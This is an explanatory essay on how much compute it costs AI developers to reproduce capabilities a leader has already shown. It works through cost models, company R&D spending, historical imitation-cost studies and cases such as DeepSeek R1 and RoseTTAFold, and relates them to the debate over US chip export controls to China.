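# Fast followers in AI: what it costs to reproduce a capability someone else has shown, and what that says about chip export controls

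## Leaders, followers and the export-control question

In artificial intelligence, a fast follower is a developer that reproduces a capability soon after another developer has shown it. The *frontier* is the most capable models at a given date and the developers that build them. A *follower* is a developer that reaches the same abilities later, and this counts as *replication* whether it used the leader's method or found another. *Compute* is the computing work that goes into developing or running AI, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips and time. The central claim about following is that reproducing a capability takes less compute, and less searching for a method that works, than reaching it first.

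The claim matters for trade policy. The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, yet their best models trail the best American models by only months. Whether this small gap means chips matter less than the US government supposed depends a good deal on how much developers gain from following a leader.

### How a frontier model is made

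R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a convenient example. DeepSeek began with pre-training, in which software adjusted a neural network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it better at predicting what comes next in a vast body of text. This produced a general model, V3. DeepSeek then trained V3 further, partly by fine-tuning, in which a model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and partly by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model tries tasks such as mathematics problems and the software rewards success. The result was R1, which writes a *chain of thought*, or intermediate reasoning, before it answers. The American company OpenAI had shown the same ability a few months earlier with its model o1. The release of o1 was an *existence proof*, a public demonstration that a capability is within reach, however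 much the developer discloses about how it was done.

The final training run is the most visible use of compute. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs), according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. But most of AI companies' compute spending goes to *experiment compute*, the trials, failed runs and tests that come before the final run, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Deployment also takes compute, and it helps further development because a model in use can generate data for training the next one.

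A follower can save on both experiments and the final training run. Knowing that a capability is possible, or reading a published paper about it, lets the follower skip experiments that would have led nowhere. The final run needs less compute because the amount required to reach an existing capability falls every year as methods and data improve. The rate of this fall is called *catch-up efficiency*. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, estimates that better algorithms alone halved the compute needed roughly every eight months over twelve years. A follower may also start from an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and train further. Or it may use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another (unauthorized distillation, if it breaks the provider's terms). It cannot easily acquire *tacit knowledge*,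 the know-how that people and teams hold without writing it down. It also still has to run experiments of its own. Epoch AI finds that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still spend much more on experiment compute than on final training runs.

### What the chip controls restrict

The US Department of Commerce introduced its first controls on advanced AI chips for China in October 2022, but Nvidia could still sell China the H800, which complied with the rule and, according to RAND, matched the performance of the banned H100. Commerce restricted the H800 only in October 2023. Chinese buyers could then still get the H20, which has far less computing power but has fast memory that suits it to running models. In December 2024 the government restricted exports of the high-bandwidth memory that such chips need. In January 2025 it tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their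 customers, after reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced at least hundreds of thousands of controlled chip dies for Huawei. Separate controls on chipmaking equipment hold back China's own production. The argument over direct sales continued through 2025. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander described an administration that repeatedly proposed allowing them and then backed away.

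The export controls are meant to slow China's AI development by limiting its access to chips. CSIS describes them as working alongside American industrial policy, with the controls restricting China's supply of compute while industrial policy increases America's. Harithas expects some chips to get past the controls, but he thinks that once a single training run needs millions of chips, China's smuggled, downgraded and home-made chips will no longer be enough to compete at the frontier. Excluding smuggled chips, he forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million (4.8 million by his itemised count). American chips are also faster, and Alexander, who compared total computing power, put the American advantage at about tenfold.

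### The inference in dispute

The argument against the controls is short enough to set out in full:

Premise 1: Chinese models trail the American frontier by months.

Premise 2: Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones.

Conclusion: Less compute is enough.

The *lag* in Premise 1 is how long ago the frontier had the capability that a follower has now. One common yardstick is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Some critics of the controls go further than the conclusion above and argue that scarcity made Chinese developers more inventive, so the policy backfired and Washington should drop it.

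The other side replies that both premises can be true without the conclusion following. A follower's lag behind a leader it can learn from does not show what the follower would achieve alone with the same compute. Researchers speak of *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data used with it, and a follower owes part of that efficiency to the leader. The *copying gain*, M, is the factor by which learning from a leader multiplies what a follower gets from its own compute. If, for illustration, the leader has ten times the follower's compute and M is 5, the follower does as well as a developer working alone with five times as many chips, and a tenfold gap in hardware looks like a twofold gap in results. An observer who compares only the finished models might credit the follower with remarkable efficiency. If the leader stopped showing new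 capabilities, or hid them well, M would fall towards 1 for whatever came next, and the tenfold gap would matter again.

The essay *America First* argues that if Chinese developers depend on frontier models for their progress, keeping pace does not mean they could take the lead if public American models stopped improving.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the size of M, which can't be inferred from the lag. If M is close to 1, Premises 1 and 2 support the conclusion, at least for the amounts of compute that Chinese developers now have. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls limited, that training on frontier models' outputs shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

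A critic of the controls can accept all of this and still object that leaders keep releasing models and rivals keep learning from them. If the copying gain is large and lasting, a follower with few chips stays close behind for as long as the race continues, and the controls delay it by a few months at most. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* takes a view of this kind, calling secrecy and denial the tools of an arms race and AI technology "too diffuse and fast-moving to contain". The follower's reply therefore supports the importance of compute for discovery, but leaves open whether restricting compute does much to a country content to follow.

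Premise 2 is also less secure than it looks. DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips from before the controls and said it trained V3 on H800s, so RAND treats its success as evidence about the early gaps in the rules. In its commentary, RAND also disputes the idea that scarcity breeds better research, since startups with little compute would then lead the field. National totals may also be the wrong measure. CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place to equip a single competitive developer, and judges that it could probably already match the largest American cluster of the time, about 100,000 GPUs. In *The State of Chinese AI* (November 2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern had supposed instead that China's smuggled chips were scattered in small lots and of little use for training a frontier model.

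### Late industrializers and fast followers

The idea that latecomers have an advantage is much older than AI. Thorstein Veblen applied it to Germany's industrial rise in 1915, but it is most often associated with Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, traces the idea to a 1951 essay that became the opening chapter of Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). In the essay, Gerschenkron disputed Marx's claim that the advanced country shows the backward one its own future, arguing that Germany had followed England's path only in a broad sense. A latecomer could adopt the accumulated technology that others had paid to develop, and it could find substitutes for conditions that the pioneer had enjoyed. Large banks supplied capital in Germany, for example, and the state did so in Russia. Latecomers also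 tended to grow faster once they began to industrialize. St John (2021), in *Gerschenkron's Model of Industrialization in the Context of Economic Backwardness*, gives industrial growth of 2 to 3% a year for Britain during its Industrial Revolution, about 6% for Germany and 8% for Russia in the 1890s, though he finds the model as a whole too loosely specified to be convincing.

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, turned this into a testable hypothesis, using the terms leader and follower. When a leader replaces an old machine, the gain is limited to what engineers have learned since it was installed. A follower's old machine was already out of date when it was installed, so replacing it with the best available one yields a bigger gain. Across 16 industrialized countries from 1870 to 1979, the rank correlation between initial productivity and later growth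 was −0.97, meaning the countries furthest behind grew fastest almost without exception. The pattern was much less consistent over shorter periods. The correlation was −0.13 for 1973–79, and it was positive for 1938–50, years of war and recovery. Abramovitz's main qualification was that a follower needs "social capability", roughly education and the institutions to organise large enterprises, before it can use what it borrows. Lewis, Davies and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and the transformation of the Soviet economy*, similarly argue that technology that looks ready to borrow can be hard for a lagging economy to absorb.

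In Abramovitz's account, a follower gains by putting the leader's knowledge into new machines. The analogy with AI is imperfect, but it shows which part of that process chip export controls restrict. They limit the follower's supply of machines, while much of the knowledge can still spread.

In November 2024 Gwern applied the phrase "fast follower" to China in a comment on the forum LessWrong. The comment replied to the article *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, which later reprinted it in full. Gwern was summarising a podcast by Steve Hsu, who had just visited Shanghai and Beijing, and took from it that China felt no need to race because it could catch up a few years later and win commercially. In an edited version of the comment, *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern uses this point against American advocates of a race. He argues that the first country to build artificial general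 intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across all intellectual work) would set its rivals racing, since they would then know it was possible and could get there by borrowing, stealing or imitating. He asks what the winner would do with its lead of a year or two.

The comment is shaky evidence of Chinese intentions. When Larks (2024) reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, a reader replied with the podcast's transcript, in which Hsu described national plans to build data centres and keep up with AI. Hsu then clarified that government and industry in China were coordinating to stay at the frontier. The argument about what happens after a leader demonstrates a capability still holds, because it doesn't depend on China choosing to hang back.

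DeepSeek's R1 arrived two months later. Technology companies' share prices fell, partly because DeepSeek had reported training V3 for only $5.6 million, and people argued over whether the chip controls were working. More than one side could cite R1 as evidence. It reproduced an American advance, as Gwern would have predicted, but DeepSeek had also devised efficient methods that American developers could study in turn. Later in 2025, Alexander described "fast follow" as China's actual plan: accept being one or two years behind in models for about a decade while building up a domestic chip industry, and put AI to work in factories, robots and weapons faster than America does.

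### Catching up and overtaking

A follower that has nearly closed the gap may be no closer to taking the lead. Epoch AI distinguishes three ways a developer can make up for having little compute: out-innovating its richer rivals, replicating their innovations, or exploiting the outputs of their models. Only the first offers a way past the frontier, because a developer can't copy what no one has yet shown. Copying also takes time. Even a developer that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Gwern expected this pattern to continue indefinitely, with China matching each achievement but always remaining six months behind, even if the sanctions ended. He called this an extreme case made for the sake of argument and said he was not very confident in it.

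Abramovitz had called catching up "self-limiting" for a related reason: the closer a follower gets, the less it has left to borrow. But he allowed that a follower could forge ahead, because a country can improve its institutions and skills while catching up. Similarly, an AI developer that saves on research by copying could put the savings into its own ideas, which is why Epoch AI grants that catching up makes a later leap easier. CSIS points to Chinese firms that skipped a stage in other industries, such as BYD, which leads in electric cars without having mastered the combustion engine.

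Which of the two matters depends on what one fears. A follower that can only copy poses little danger of China being first to some decisive capability, however short its lag. But if the danger is China having the capability at all, a lag of months is hardly any protection, and Gwern's question about what the leader would do in those months still needs an answer.

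## What it costs to be first and what it costs to follow

A developer that reaches a capability first pays for the search for a method that works (E, for experiments) and for the final training run that uses the method (F). A follower pays for a final run of its own, F′, which may be cheaper than the leader's. It also has to repeat some fraction of the leader's search, s. Finally, it pays I, the cost of learning to use what it copies, such as adapting published code to its own chips or cleaning data taken from a rival's model. As a share of the leader's cost, the follower pays:

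(sE + F′ + I) / (E + F)

Suppose the leader uses 4 units on experiments and 1 on the final training run. The follower repeats a quarter of the search (s = 0.25), trains its model with half as many units (F′ = 0.5) and needs none to learn to use what it copies (I = 0). It uses 1 unit on experiments and 0.5 on training, a total of 1.5, which is 0.3 of the leader's 5. If the units are compute and a developer working alone would have needed all 5, the copying gain M is 5 divided by 1.5, or about 3.3.

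The result moves a good deal with s and I. Keeping E, F and F′ as they are:

| | s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I = 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| I = 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| I = 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The search affects the follower's cost most because it is the largest item. Repeating half of the search instead of a quarter adds 0.2 of the leader's total cost, while cutting the final run from 0.5 to 0.25 saves only 0.05 of that total. A follower that has to repeat the whole search and also spend a unit on learning to use what it copied pays more than the leader did.

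The formula leaves out the cost of serving users. The leader and the follower each pay to run their models for their own customers, and copying does little to change that cost.

### Experiments, final runs and users at OpenAI

The example's four-to-one ratio of experiments to final run is probably too low for a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimated the breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from figures in The Information and The New York Times. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference (running models for users), and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure was an accounting charge spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. It added training and research together, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them, for a total of about $5 billion in research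 and development (R&D).

Epoch AI estimated that about $500 million of the $5 billion went to final runs, based on its cost estimates for each model that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. Final runs were therefore about 7% of the total of some $6.8 billion, and serving users was about 26%. The other two-thirds or so went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, basic research, and models that OpenAI trained but never released.

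The largest final run was GPT-4.5's, and its estimated cost rests on wide ranges: 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million and the high ends nearly $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the R&D total. That total is also uncertain, because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and includes a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years probably doesn't exaggerate the role of experiments. If OpenAI spread them over three or four years, it spent more on research in 2024 than Epoch AI supposed, and final runs were a smaller share.

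With these proportions, E is about nine times F. The follower in the worked example would then pay 27.5% of the leader's cost, slightly less than before. But s would matter even more, because the follower's share would range from 5% if it skipped the whole search to 95% if it repeated all of it. Nine is best treated as an upper figure for the search behind any one capability, because some of OpenAI's research in 2024 was for models that came later or were abandoned.

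The cost of leading has also kept rising. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of that year at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of it for R&D and half to serve users.

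### Followers that still experiment

A follower that skips most of the leader's search should put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs than the leader does. In the worked example, the final run accounts for a fifth of the leader's spending and a third of the follower's. If s and I were both zero, it would account for all of the follower's spending.

MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) made it possible to check this when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their R&D compute spending. MiniMax had spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Zhipu $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, matched each sum to the models the company released over a twelve-month window starting one quarter later. They estimated the number of operations in each final run and converted it into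 dollars using a range of assumptions about rental prices and chip utilization. Final runs came to 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

For every dollar on final runs, MiniMax spent about $3.40 on other R&D compute and Zhipu about $7.10. These ratios are hard to reconcile with a very small s. If each company's final runs cost half of what the leader paid for the same capabilities, and the leader divided its spending as OpenAI did, MiniMax's ratio implies an s of about 0.18 and Zhipu's about 0.38. This counts the cost of learning to use copied material as part of the search. Following would then cost MiniMax 21% of what the leader spent and Zhipu 39%.

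Much depends here on the supposition about final runs. The two companies spent roughly $109 million and $189 million on other R&D compute, or 2% and 4% of OpenAI's $4.5 billion. If that money had bought everything that OpenAI's did, s would be tiny after all. It presumably did not, since OpenAI was also paying for a much larger model in GPT-4.5 and for research towards later ones, but no one has matched the budgets to a common list of capabilities. Some of the followers' experiments must also have tested their own ideas rather than repeated a leader's search. The disclosures are therefore fairly good evidence that search remains the larger part of a follower's own spending, but much weaker evidence of how that spending compares with the leader's.

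Denain and Wu also caution that three companies are too few to settle whether followers save on experiments, since MiniMax's higher share of R&D spending on final runs fits the idea and Zhipu's does not. MiniMax's share also depends on Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo's final runs, the share falls to about 12%, though this understates the figure for MiniMax's other models because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Zhipu's disclosed spending covers only the computing services it bought from others, so its actual R&D spending was higher and the share spent on final runs was lower. All the shares are calculated in dollars. Counting operations instead would narrow the gap between experiments and final runs, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while engineers debug or restart failed jobs.

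A follower cannot skip straight to the final run, partly because good settings for one model may be wrong for another. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says the later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, lack a developed theory. The team therefore had to run several experiments to find the best settings for its base model. For the fine-tuning stage, it tried four learning rates (how far each step of training moves the parameters), using 256 GPUs for 36 hours on each. The four trials took nearly 37,000 GPU-hours, but about 9,000 would have been enough if the team had known the right rate in advance. A follower that had the leader's paper would still need trials like these if it started from a different base model.

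### What DeepSeek's stated costs include

The DeepSeek figures that became famous as the price of catching up with OpenAI are estimates of only the F′ term in the formula. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts the hours that Nvidia H800 chips spent on V3's final run and multiplies them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek gave a figure for R1 on the same basis eight months after the model's release, when *Nature* published the research. That figure also appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

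| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The first three rows add up to the $5.6 million for V3, and the last three to the $294,000 for R1. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3, so the $294,000 is only the cost of turning that base model into R1. Someone starting from nothing would have to pay for both, which comes to about $5.9 million.

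DeepSeek's arithmetic seems sound for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a general formula for training compute to V3's size and data and gets about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its dollar figure, $2.9 million, is lower than DeepSeek's because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour. The paper concludes that V3 fits the usual relation between a model's size and the compute needed to train it.

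DeepSeek also disclosed the main omission. The V3 report says its total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component to see what it contributes. DeepSeek had already paid to test two of V3's central design features in its predecessor, V2. DeepSeek also used a model in the R1 series to teach V3 some of its reasoning, and the 5,000 hours for later training can hardly include training that model. For R1, DeepSeek mentions preparatory experiments on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, using A100 chips, but its table has no row for them. Neither total includes salaries.

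A stated cost of this kind can be much smaller than a company's research budget, as MiniMax shows. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the cost of reinforcement learning for MiniMax's M1 model as $530,000, for three weeks on 512 H800s. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year it released M1, more than 250 times as much.

DeepSeek has published no such total, so outsiders have to estimate it from the company's hardware. The cluster of 10,000 A100s that RAND cites could deliver 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. An A100 does this sort of work at about a third of an H800's speed, so a year's use would equal roughly ten times the compute in V3's final run. DeepSeek could have used that much for experiments on those chips, but how much it did use is unknown. RAND also reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on high-end chips the company's primary constraint,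 which he would have had little reason to say if it needed only 2,048 H800s for two months.

As a rough guess, DeepSeek spent $26 million to $48 million on R&D compute in total, assuming its $5.9 million final runs took the same share as MiniMax's or Zhipu's. That is about five to nine times the famous figure, but at most about a hundredth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Critics of the chip controls could fairly say that DeepSeek still looks very economical, though the comparison exaggerates its saving on any single capability because OpenAI's $5 billion paid for many models and much unfinished research.

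Comparing one final run with another is fairer. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵, though it calls the o1 figure speculative and bases it on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. By those estimates, F′ was a tenth of F. Using a tenth instead of a half in the worked example lowers the follower's cost from 0.3 of the leader's to 0.22. The much smaller final run reduces the total only modestly because most of the follower's remaining cost is search.

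### Imitation costs in older industries

Economists have long argued that firms would have little reason to innovate if rivals could copy them for much less than the original cost. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) was the first study to measure the difference. It covered 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States, with both firms and products chosen more or less at random. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, so the study could use actual costs for those. For the other 14, it used the innovating firm's estimate of the cost of copying, which might well be too high because the firm could overrate the difficulty of copying its own work.

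Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation on average and took about 70% as long. The researchers considered only legal imitation and counted every expense up to the product's launch: applied research, product specification, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. If a patent stood in the way, they included the cost of inventing around it. For patented products, the firms estimated that the patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, and by about 30% for prescription drugs.

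An average of 0.65 is about twice the worked example's 0.3, probably because the expenses counted include building a plant and launching a product, which a chemical imitator still has to do however much it learns from the innovator. If research made up a little under half of the innovator's cost, an imitator that repeated a quarter of the research and paid everything else in full would spend 65% of that cost. If research made up 90%, roughly its share of OpenAI's R&D compute, the same imitator would spend only about a third. Copying may therefore be cheaper in AI even if followers are no better at learning from leaders than chemical firms were. Mansfield found that research's share of the innovator's costs helped explain why some products were cheaper to imitate than others.

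Mansfield's figures for time need more care because they run from the start of the imitator's own research to its launch. If an imitator began only when the original went on sale and took 70% as long as a two-year project, it would launch almost 17 months after the original. Lags of a few months in AI imply that projects are shorter or that followers start work before the leader's release.

Products also varied widely around both averages. For about half of them, the ratio of imitation cost to innovation cost was either below 0.40 or above 0.90, according to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, even though the copies were no better than the originals. Often the innovator had know-how, gained from long experience with related products, that its patents did not disclose and rivals could not easily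 get, at least for a while.

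## How knowing that something works shortens the search

A follower can skip part of the leader's search even if the leader publishes nothing about its method. Once a developer releases a model with a new ability, its rivals know that at least one method works, so they no longer risk spending years on something impossible. The product also gives them hints about the method. If a model answers hard questions in seconds and costs little to use, its developer can't be running thousands of attempts at each one. Very long outputs suggest that the model works through problems in text. A setting for how long the model thinks suggests that more thinking improves the results.

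Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modelled research races in which firms are unsure how hard the project is. A rival's success puts a firm behind, but it may also be a sign that the project is easier than it looked, so the firm can expect to need less time. Choi suggests the model may help explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation, presumably because releasing it would encourage their rivals.

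### A search among twenty approaches

Suppose there are 20 plausible approaches to some capability, and testing each one costs one unit. Before anyone has succeeded, there is a 30% chance that exactly one approach works and a 70% chance that none does. The leader tests them in random order and stops if it finds the one that works.

If there is a working approach, the leader finds it after 10.5 tests on average. If there is none, it pays for all 20. Its expected cost is therefore:

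0.3 × 10.5 + 0.7 × 20 = 17.15 units

Only 30% of such attempts succeed. At an average of 17.15 units per attempt, each success takes about 57 units (17.15 / 0.3), of which about 47 go to failed attempts.

A follower that knows only that one of the 20 approaches works expects to spend 10.5 units finding it. If hints narrow the list to five, including the right one, it expects to spend 3 units, and the leader's search costs about 19 times as much as the follower's.

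Counting the final training run makes the follower's relative advantage much smaller, because the follower has to pay for that run too. If a final run costs each side 10 units, the leader's cost per success rises to about 67 and the follower's to 13, so the ratio falls from about 19 to about 5.

The result also depends on how likely success seemed in advance. The last two columns show the leader's total cost per success divided by the follower's. Both costs include a final run.

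| Chance that any approach works | Leader's search per success | Ratio without hints | Ratio with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 190.5 | 9.8 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 57.2 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 70% | 19.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 12.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Knowing that something works shortens the search a lot if most people doubted it was possible, but very little if everyone expected it to work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that inventing something is "about 100 times harder" than copying it, according to Dataconomy. He was talking about difficulty rather than cost, but for the ratio in this example to reach 100, even with hints, the initial chance of success would have to be as low as about 1.5%.

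The cost per success includes failed projects, which a comparison of two companies' spending on one capability would miss. A leader that succeeded has spent only 10.5 units on its search on average, or 20.5 with the final run. That is 1.6 times what a follower with hints spends, and exactly what a follower without hints spends. Knowing that the capability is possible therefore saves nothing compared with the leader's successful project. The follower saves by not having to start the projects that failed, so the saving should show up when comparing whole research budgets.

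A release can also lead more developers to try. In the example, a developer acting alone should start only if the capability is worth more than about 67 units to it, while a follower with hints should start if it is worth more than 13. Many developers may value the capability somewhere between those two amounts. Epoch AI describes a similar "four minute mile" effect, in which other developers see a breakthrough, realise they can do it too and put their effort into reproducing it.

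### Doubtful assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is that one test settles whether an approach works. DeepSeek began by trying reinforcement learning on two of its own models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, neither improved meaningfully on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark, and their answers grew longer but more repetitive. The same approach produced large gains on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. A developer that stopped after the small models would have wrongly rejected the approach. Size wasn't the only factor, because DeepSeek also got gains from a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics.

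Knowing that a capability exists gives a follower a reason to retry a failed approach on a larger model. The retry can take far more compute than the first trial, for example if the follower moves from a model with 7 billion parameters to one with 671 billion.

Hints can also be wrong. Suppose the follower tests its five favoured approaches first and then the other 15. If the right approach is among the five, the follower uses 3 units on average. Otherwise it uses 5 units on the wrong approaches and then an average of 8 more, for a total of 13. If the hints are right half the time, the expected total is 8 units. If they are right only a quarter of the time, it is 10.5, the same as with no hints.

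The assumption that only one approach works is also unlikely to hold. If four of the 20 would work whenever any does, a follower without hints needs only 4.2 tests on average, while the leader's search still costs about 51 units per success because most of that cost is for attempts where nothing works. Nor is random order realistic, since experienced researchers try the most promising ideas first, which shortens the leader's search as well as the follower's and makes hints less useful. Assuming that both final runs cost the same probably understates the follower's advantage. If the follower's run cost 5 units instead of 10, the ratio with hints would be about 8. Nobody can observe the 30%, even afterwards.

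### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

One of the best-documented attempts to reproduce an AI breakthrough from partial information comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and researchers had tried for decades to predict that shape from the sequence. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than any other entry at CASP14, a blind test of prediction methods. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, whose trRosetta was the next best method, then set out to match AlphaFold 2.

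DeepMind had not yet published its method, but it had described the outline at the CASP14 conference. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas that they took from it:

- The network starts from the sequences of related proteins instead of statistics calculated from them.
- It uses attention, a technique that lets a network relate distant parts of the chain to each other.
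- It passes information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein.
- It refines the positions of the atoms directly, with a network that treats a rotated protein as the same protein.
- Training adjusts the whole system at once, from the input sequence to the final coordinates.

According to Epoch AI, the detailed architecture, loss functions (the measures of error that training tries to reduce) and training innovations were unknown until DeepMind published its paper on 15 July 2021.

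Baek and colleagues tried different combinations of the five ideas and many ways of passing information between parts of the network. They first built a two-track network that performed considerably better than trRosetta. Adding a third track for three-dimensional coordinates produced RoseTTAFold, which processed sequence, distances and positions together, whereas AlphaFold 2 computed positions only after processing the other two. An independent service was already testing RoseTTAFold in mid-May 2021, and the paper appeared on the same day as DeepMind's, about seven months after CASP14.

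RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Its average TM-score on the CASP14 proteins, a measure of how closely a predicted structure matches the real one, was about 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI's readings from a chart. Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold's training took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹, assuming that its 64 GPUs ran at 30% of their maximum speed for four weeks. Because RoseTTAFold was less accurate, this difference doesn't show that copying takes less compute, and Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was the more efficient of the two. Neither figure includes the designs that each team tried and dropped, so the comparison is little help in estimating the resources the search took.

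Baek and colleagues give several possible reasons for the remaining gap. Their hardware had too little memory for larger models, and DeepMind's architecture or loss function may have been better. DeepMind also used several GPUs for days on individual predictions, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one GPU after an initial database search. Baek's team had wondered from the start whether anyone could reach such accuracy "outside of a world-leading deep learning company". AlphaFold 2 proved that the problem could be solved with DeepMind's staff and computers, but not that a university laboratory could solve it.

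The case is good evidence that a capable group with an outline of the method can reproduce most of a capability in months. It is weaker evidence for the value of knowing only that something is possible, because the group had the outline too. The Baker laboratory was also already second in the field and would presumably have made some of this progress anyway.

### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI disclosed less about o1, which it released in preview on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. Its charts showed o1's accuracy on AIME rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. The announcement also said the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck, and it included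 some examples of the reasoning. But it did not describe the algorithm, the training data or the size of the model. Users saw only a summary of the chain of thought, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest.

Several developers soon had their own reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview came out in November 2024, Google released an experimental reasoning version of Gemini in December, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME problems and o1 scored 79.2%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that R1 initially trailed o1 by 12 points on a broader set of reasoning benchmarks. By their measure, DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

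Counting from o1's release may understate how long followers took to catch up, because OpenAI had probably finished the model some time before announcing it. Epoch AI makes this point and reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic had probably done much of the work already, because two weeks is very little time for a search.

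Outsiders disagreed about how o1 worked. One theory was tree search, in which a program explores many branching sequences of steps and keeps the promising ones, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo did with moves in the board game Go. *OpenAI o1*, an online primer, compares o1's reasoning to the training data that AlphaGo generated with tree search. Another theory was a process reward model, a second model that grades each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. *o1 a technical primer* argues that o1 used no explicit search and had learned, through reinforcement learning, to search within its chain of thought.

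The public clues didn't settle which theory was right. Cloutier and colleagues recall that OpenAI's earlier paper on process rewards was one of the signs that the company was working on reasoning. The o1 announcement also reported a score of 93% on AIME when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers, which could easily have encouraged followers to build scoring models. The charts showing better results with longer thinking were consistent with both theories.

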